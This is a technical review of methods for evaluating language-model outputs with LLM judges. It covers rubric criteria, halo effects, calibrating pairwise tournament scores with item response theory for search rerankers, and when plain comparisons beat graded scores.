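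Even with perfect weights, the result would depend on who assesses the criteria. In MultiPref, another dataset, four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also said which answer was better overall. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* examined 2,707 comparisons in which the criteria gave a winner without conflicting, both by one person's own judgments and by the average judgments of the other three. The winner by the person's own judgments contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of cases, while the winner by the others' judgments contradicted it in 28.8%. In these comparisons, people disagreed mostly about which answer did better on the criteria, rather than about how to weigh them.

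### Overlapping criteria

One reason conflicts are uncommon may be that different criteria partly measure the same thing. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on Arena-Hard, covering correctness, completeness, style, conciseness and safety. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden variables that explain why grades move together. Correctness, completeness and style depended strongly on the same variable, with loadings of about 0.8, where a loading of 1 would mean that a criterion measured only that variable. Together, the fitted loadings imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style.

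This correlation may arise because good models write answers that are both correct and well presented, or because the judge forms one general impression and lets it affect every grade, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to separate these explanations in essay grading by using a statistical model to remove each essay's overall quality and measuring the correlation that remained. The LLM judges showed a clearly stronger halo effect than one set of trained human raters, but about the same as another. For the same human raters, the measure ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the LLM judges. Halo figures from different studies are therefore not comparable.

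When criteria overlap, an answer can also earn credit several times for the same property. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, two answers respond to a question about longer opening hours. One explains both benefits and drawbacks, but the other scores higher because its single recommendation satisfies three similar criteria.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests treating a criterion as redundant if removing it would change only the points and not what the rubric measures. Criteria can be related without being redundant. For example, code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but it can compile and still fail them. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* has an LLM reject a new criterion if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning.

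*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) argues against removing similar criteria. Its method has an LLM write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles and deletes only exact duplicates. If several roles independently ask for the same thing, the repetition may be evidence that it matters. This argument is weaker when one model plays every role, since the repetition may only reflect that model's habits. If a criterion is more important, a larger weight is also easier to inspect than three versions of the same question.

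### False precision

A score such as 0.65 can look more exact than the judgments behind it. In *Autorubric* (2026), two LLM judges assessed reports by three research systems on 931 criteria. The judges agreed on 82.9% of the criteria for xAI's system, which was the weakest and whose failures were easier to recognise. They agreed on 77.2% for OpenAI's system and 75.4% for Google's, which was the best.

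Suppose two judges score an answer on 20 equally weighted criteria. Judges who agree on 78% of criteria will disagree on about 4.4 of these. If the disagreements are independent and equally likely to go either way, the difference between the judges' total scores has a standard deviation of √4.4 / 20, or about 0.10. Each criterion is worth 0.05, so a difference of one or two criteria between answers may depend on the choice of judge. If one judge is consistently stricter, the totals can differ by even more.

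Adding similar criteria does not correct a judge's errors, because a judge that misreads an answer may make the same mistake on all of them. It can also make the rubric look more reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability statistic, rises when criteria agree, and near-duplicates agree almost perfectly. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that this kind of statistic also depends on how varied the assessed answers are, so it does not describe the judge. The paper recommends using answers with known labels to measure how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails each criterion. These error rates also show which criteria need rewriting.

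### Why separate comparison sets share no scale

Criteria can also connect comparisons that have nothing else in common. Suppose a search engine finds three excellent documents for one query and three useless ones for another. A judge compares the documents within each query, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives them scores of 1, 0 and −1 in both cases, so the best useless document gets the same score as the best excellent one.

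Bradley–Terry scores fitted separately for each query cannot be compared directly across queries, because each fit has its own arbitrary zero point. The size of a unit can also differ, because a judge may express stronger preferences on some queries than on others. Model leaderboards avoid the problem because the same models answer many prompts, which links the comparisons. Documents differ from query to query, so separate tournaments among each query's candidates have no such link.

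Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, create a link by assessing every document on the same five yes-or-no criteria. Their method is for evaluating rerankers, models that put search results in order. It has three steps:

1. **Tournament.** For each query, an LLM judge reads the candidate documents in groups of ten and scores each one from −5 to 5. A program converts every score gap within a group into a soft target and fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the groups for that query.
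2. **Criteria.** The judge decides whether each document passes the five criteria, which range from having the right topic to treating it in depth.
3. **Calibration.** An item response model uses the results on the shared criteria to put the tournament scores for all queries on one scale.

### Linking the scores

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it puts students on one scale according to their answers to common questions. Here the documents are the students and the criteria are the questions. The chance that a document with score θ passes a criterion is

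P(pass) = σ(γ(θ − β))

where σ is the logistic function. The difficulty β is the score at which a document has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination γ determines how sharply that chance rises as the score increases. With γ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the criterion as the opponent, so the five criteria act as opponents that every document faces.

With Qwen3.5-397B as the judge, the criterion "directly answers the query" had a discrimination of 1.16 and a difficulty of 0.71. A document with a calibrated score of 1.5 therefore passes with probability σ(1.16 × (1.5 − 0.71)) = σ(0.92), or about 71%. The same calculation gives its chances on the other criteria:

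| Criterion | Discrimination γ | Difficulty β | Chance of passing at θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic is related to the query | 1.17 | −2.57 | 99% |
| Contains specific, useful information | 1.05 | −2.00 | 98% |
| Discusses the particular subject or detail | 0.94 | −0.25 | 84% |
| Directly answers the query | 1.16 | 0.71 | 71% |
| Treats the topic in depth | 0.69 | 4.12 | 14% |

To get from a tournament score to a calibrated one, the program estimates a scale factor τ and an offset α for each query:

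calibrated score = τ × tournament score + α

It chooses these numbers so that the predicted chances of passing match the judge's results on the criteria as closely as possible. Suppose two documents from different queries both have a tournament score of 1. If the first query has τ = 1 and α = 0.5, its document gets a calibrated score of 1.5. If the second has τ = 2 and α = −3, its document gets −1, and its chance of directly answering the query is 12%.

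Because τ is always positive, calibration never changes the tournament's order of documents for a single query. The criteria determine how documents for different queries compare. The scale factors varied about threefold between queries, so correcting only the zero point would not have been enough.

Finally, the program averages each document's five chances of passing, weighted by discrimination, to get a relevance value between 0 and 1. The document in the table gets 0.78.

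### Tests against people

Schmidt and colleagues hired 46 people to grade search results without showing them the benchmark labels, the scores or which reranker had chosen each document. The graders produced 7,080 grades for 2,268 documents. Across queries, the Spearman correlation between a query's average human grade and its average tournament score was 0.538 before calibration and 0.795 after it. This is the most direct evidence that the criteria put different queries on a common scale.

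They also tested how well the relevance values distinguish useful documents from the rest. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen useful document scores higher than a randomly chosen one that is not useful, with ties counting as half. AUC was 0.910 for the calibrated values and 0.651 for the benchmarks' own yes-or-no labels. Much of the labels' disadvantage came from ties, because in about half of these pairs both documents had the same label. When the labels differed, the useful document had the higher one about four times in five.

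Retrieval researchers usually compare rerankers by nDCG. This metric adds up the relevance of the listed documents, giving those further down the list less weight, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. On NanoBEIR, a collection of 13 small retrieval datasets, nDCG differed significantly between the two rerankers in 34.1% of pairs with the original labels and in 63.5% with the calibrated relevance values.

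Finding more differences is an improvement only if they are real. In 185 cases, just one of the two versions agreed with the human graders about which of two rerankers was better. The calibrated version was the one that agreed in 72.4% of these cases, against about 53% expected by chance. The questions for the 46 graders closely resembled the rubric, which probably favoured the method, but the calibrated version also agreed with a separate set of expert grades on every pair of rerankers that those grades could distinguish.

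Most of the extra separation between rerankers came from the criteria. Schmidt and colleagues separated about as many pairs of rerankers when they left out the tournament and used only the share of criteria each document passed. The tournament mainly helped order documents that passed the same criteria. Three other LLM judges preferred the tournament's top ten results to those from the criteria alone in 81% to 99% of the queries where they had a preference, although LLM judges may share biases.

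The calibrated values also look more precise than they are. When two rerankers' results differed by at least 0.20, the human graders agreed with the calibrated metric 96.8% of the time. When they differed by less than 0.02, agreement was 47.2%, about chance level, so Schmidt and colleagues treat such differences as ties.

### What is specific to document retrieval

The method relies on criteria that suit every query and can be roughly ordered from easy to hard. This works for relevance, because a document that directly answers a query will almost always be on the right topic. Open-ended prompts often need their own criteria, and a poem and a medical answer may share few useful ones. The qualities being judged may also conflict, as accuracy and style do in the four-criterion example, and one score per answer cannot represent that. Schmidt and colleagues suggest calibrating chatbot comparisons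 with shared criteria and using separate scores for qualities such as correctness and safety, but they have not tested either idea.

Some of the limits would matter for chatbots too. The criteria measure whether a document appears relevant, not whether its claims are true. They also assess each document alone, so a second document that repeats the first gets full credit. Scores are comparable only within one calibration, and adding new documents requires new judgments and another fit.

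*CalibratedRubric* (2026) applies item response theory outside retrieval, using it to choose which criteria to keep in a rubric for open-ended tasks. These criteria reproduced a reference ranking better than randomly chosen ones in all six sets of results. On a set of financial research tasks, the method reached its target correlation with far fewer criteria. The paper describes the main benefit as a more reliable and economical evaluation, "not a universal ranking reversal".

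## When is a plain comparison the better measurement?

A score gap is only as reliable as the grades it is calculated from. A judge that gives scores needs a stable standard for what each score means, such as a 7, and has to apply it to every answer. A judge can pick the better of two answers without using a scale.

### Doing without a scale

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) describes how two conference reviewers can use very different ranges of scores for the same opinions. A common remedy is to keep only the order of each reviewer's scores. LLM judges have similar trouble. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), an LLM rated replies from 0 to 10 on a list of features, and the ratings clustered between 5 and 7 unless the prompt defined the scale and discouraged middling grades. The prompt for comparing replies did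 not have to define a scale.

Squeezing grades into part of a scale does not change which answer is better, but it produces ties when the judge rounds them. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of hypothesis discovery, 95% to 98% of grades in scientific fields were at least 4 out of 5. The models' average grades in each field were less than a point apart, while their Elo ratings from direct comparisons were 345 to 490 points apart. The paper calls this a compression of 430 to 725 times, but that ratio means little because it divides Elo points by grade points.

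*PersEvalBench* (2026) is a cleaner test because the better answer is known. Five judges assessed 403 pairs in which only one answer used a user's personal history appropriately. When they graded the answers separately from 1 to 5, the right answer scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they compared the answers directly, they chose the right one 89.0% of the time. Counting ties as half right raises the accuracy of grading to 81%, which reduces the advantage of comparing from 26 points to about 8. When the grades differed, the right answer almost always had the higher one. Comparing helped mainly by breaking ties, as it did in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*.

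Although scores can always be turned into comparisons, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that scores are guaranteed to contain at least as much information only if both have the same amount of noise. They recruited 100 online workers for each of seven tasks and randomly assigned them to compare items or score them. Comparisons derived from scores had more errors in six of the seven tasks. When workers judged the sizes of circles, for example, the error rate was 17%, against 6% for direct comparisons. Comparing was also faster in every task.

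A plain comparison discards the margin between two responses, so it is the better measurement only if it reduces noise enough to make up for that loss. When two models are nearly equal and the gaps between their scores are normally distributed, knowing only the winner gives 64% of the information in the margin. The comparison must therefore remove more than 36% of the variance in the gaps. On a leaderboard, much of that variance arises because each model does better on some prompts than on others, and no judging format can remove it. If the judge's grading errors cause less than 36% of the variance, graded gaps are the better measurement however accurate the comparisons are.

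### The same judges scoring, ranking and comparing

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested three formats with the same judges in a study of reinforcement learning, in which a program learned by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft. Yu wrote 2,046 short descriptions of what happened from some moment to the end of an attempt, and formed 6,792 pairs from them. Two Gemini models scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked whole groups of descriptions, and compared 823 of the pairs directly. Yu checked these judgments against the reward that the simulator gave for the same stretch of flight. The table counts ties as half right.

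| Judge | Accuracy, scoring | Accuracy, ranking | Accuracy, comparing | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash, the stronger judge, was better at ranking but worse at scoring. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of its pairs tied when it scored, compared with only 2.7% when it ranked. Ties explain only part of the difference in accuracy. If half of the pairs tie, a scoring accuracy of 55.3% implies about 61% on the pairs with different scores, still below the 65.7% its rankings reached on all pairs.

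All these figures are low, partly because the simulator's reward does not quite match the goal in the prompt. Both judges ranked a crash below a safe outcome every time. They often disagreed with the reward when one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time, but in 76% of those timeouts the lander was already still on the pad. The experiment used only one task and two judges from the same model family. It also did not test probability-weighted scores, which would have broken many of the ties.

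Plain comparisons still favour an option that wins often over one with a higher mean. In one of Yu's simulations, an action won 90% of comparisons but had a lower mean because its rare losses were large. In all 20 runs, programs that learned only from comparisons failed to choose the action with the highest mean.

### A close pair and a distant pair

Judges contradict themselves most often on close pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that common reliability tests are misleading for this reason, because they give every pair the same weight. Suppose one pair of models is 20 Elo points apart and another is 500 points apart, and a judge compares each pair on 100 prompts:

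| | Close pair | Distant pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap in Elo points | 20 | 500 |
| Expected wins for the better model | 53 | 95 |
| Expected wins if the judge picks at random | 50 | 50 |
| Wins lost | 3 | 45 |

When the judge picks at random, the better model gets three fewer wins in the close pair and 45 fewer in the distant one. But a test that swaps the order of the answers and counts changed verdicts would give the judge the same result for both pairs.

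Brocai and Becker use the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood to make this point. Reversing one verdict changes it by the rating gap in logits, which is 0.12 for the close pair and 2.88 for the distant one. These numbers measure how surprising the reversal is, not how far it moves the ratings. A reversal shifts one win in either pair. But even a perfect judge should pick the weaker model 47% of the time in the close pair, and only 5% of the time in the distant one.

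They tested six small judges on the 200 school texts and on 200 student essays. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, they checked how well a judge's consistency after a swap predicted the accuracy of its ranking. The Spearman correlation was 0.90 for the most distant quarter of pairs but only 0.25 for the closest quarter. For all pairs it was 0.56, which was not statistically significant.

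In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict in only 22% of the school-text pairs, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict in 78% of the pairs, but its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69. Consistency can also make a judge look better than it is. GPT-5.4-mini was about as consistent as GPT-5.4-nano, but its correlation was 0.83.

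Twelve data points is a small sample, and the texts varied widely in difficulty. At the top of a leaderboard, where models may be nine points apart, nearly all the pairs that decide the order are close. In the example, the three lost wins account for the better model's entire 20-point lead. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when the models are similar.

Yu's training results show how much errors on close pairs can harm training. Spacecraft trained on an LLM judge's rankings landed in only 27% of attempts, compared with 92% for those trained on error-free comparisons. Early in training, almost every attempt crashed, and the judge was right only 53% of the time when two crashes were about equally bad.

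### When style decides the comparison

Judges also agree with one another more when they compare than when they grade. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimates how reliable a single judge would be with unlimited prompts, defined as the share of the variation in its results that reflects differences between models that other judges also find. For current judges grading from 0 to 5, the share was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the benchmark. It was 0.99 for comparisons, although that test had only 11 models. But judges can also agree because they share a bias.

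*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested for such biases. Four open models judged pairs of MT-Bench answers. Another model then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The new style reversed about 35% of preferences when the judges compared the answers directly, and 9% when they graded each answer from 1 to 7. Llama 3.3 70B was no more resistant than the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

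In another test, both answers followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style. Judges comparing the two answers could call a tie but did so in 2% to 7% of comparisons, while grading each answer separately produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases.

A format that often produces ties will rarely reverse a preference, so the 9% might only mean that the grades were insensitive. A third test, in which one answer followed all the instructions and the other broke one, two or three, makes this less likely. Making the worse answer assertive hardly affected the grades' accuracy but made comparisons much less accurate, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions.

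*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect with a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two engineers may pick the more fluent speaker, because fluency is the easiest difference to notice. An interviewer who assesses each candidate alone focuses more on whether that person can do the job. The experiment used ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and misleading pairs in which the worse answer looks better but does not follow the instruction. The table shows agreement with human preferences.

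| Judge | Ordinary, grading | Ordinary, comparing | Misleading, grading | Misleading, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparison was more accurate than grading on ordinary pairs and less accurate on misleading ones, though only slightly less for GPT-4o. The scoring method may explain part of this pattern. Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted grades only on the misleading pairs, and ties between grades probably made grading less accurate on the ordinary ones.

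### Is the fault in comparing or in recording only a winner?

Tripathi and colleagues changed two things at once. In their comparisons, the judge saw both answers and could record only a winner or a tie, while in their grading it saw one answer at a time and used a seven-step scale. Their results alone cannot show which difference mattered.

Other evidence suggests that the problem lies in how judges compare answers. Jeong and colleagues examined 100 wrong verdicts on misleading pairs and found that in 64 of them the judge correctly described the worse answer's flaws but chose it anyway. They then had the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 36.1% to 54.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed. The judge still reported only a winner, so the improvement came from changing how it compared the answers.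 *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) also found that a judge's rating of an answer can change when it sees other answers, so recording grades does not prevent the problem.

Recording only a winner can still greatly magnify the effect of a small bias. Suppose an assertive tone adds 0.2 points to the gap a judge perceives between two otherwise equal answers. With hard labels, the assertive model wins every such comparison. With a soft target and a slope of 0.5, it gets 0.525 of a win each time, equivalent to a lead of about 17 Elo points.

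Direct comparisons are sensitive enough to separate close answers, but that sensitivity can also let an irrelevant difference decide the result. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a judge of recorded speech gave almost the same grades after researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip. In direct comparisons, its preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Other judges reacted less consistently to silence.

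### Choosing a format

A plain comparison is enough for choosing between two answers, or for ranking models whose failures are about equally serious. If a few bad failures matter more than many small improvements, the judge also has to record how much better each winner is. A comparison can't show whether an answer is good enough to use, because one answer wins even when both are bad. To find that out, a developer needs to grade each answer separately or check it against pass-or-fail criteria.

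Trustworthy score gaps help most when there are at most a few hundred prompts. Adding more prompts does not remove a judge's own preferences. In Anand's test, the smallest difference in win rate that one judge could reliably detect fell from 19.1 points with 30 prompts to 10.1 with 500. His variance estimates imply that it would stay near 9 points even with unlimited prompts. With 500 prompts, adding a second judge lowered it from 10.1 points to 7.5.

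Direct comparison is most useful when the candidates are close, since separate grades will often tie. Style and position also have the most influence in these cases, so the judge should see both orders, be allowed to declare a tie, and assess each answer before comparing them. Anand found that a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. Yagubyan found that forcing a choice can also produce unstable winners. When the candidates are far apart, either format will usually put them in the right order, and grading needs fewer calls to the judge. Ranking several answers at once also keeps the number of calls low.

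With human labels, a developer can check whether people agree with the judge more often when its score gap is larger. If so, the gaps are worth using. Otherwise, as with the two Qwen judges on the French votes, it is safer to use only the winners, and safer still to use a better judge. Without human labels, a developer can ask the judge for both a winner and a score gap in the same response, rank the models by winners for now, and test the gaps once some human votes are available.
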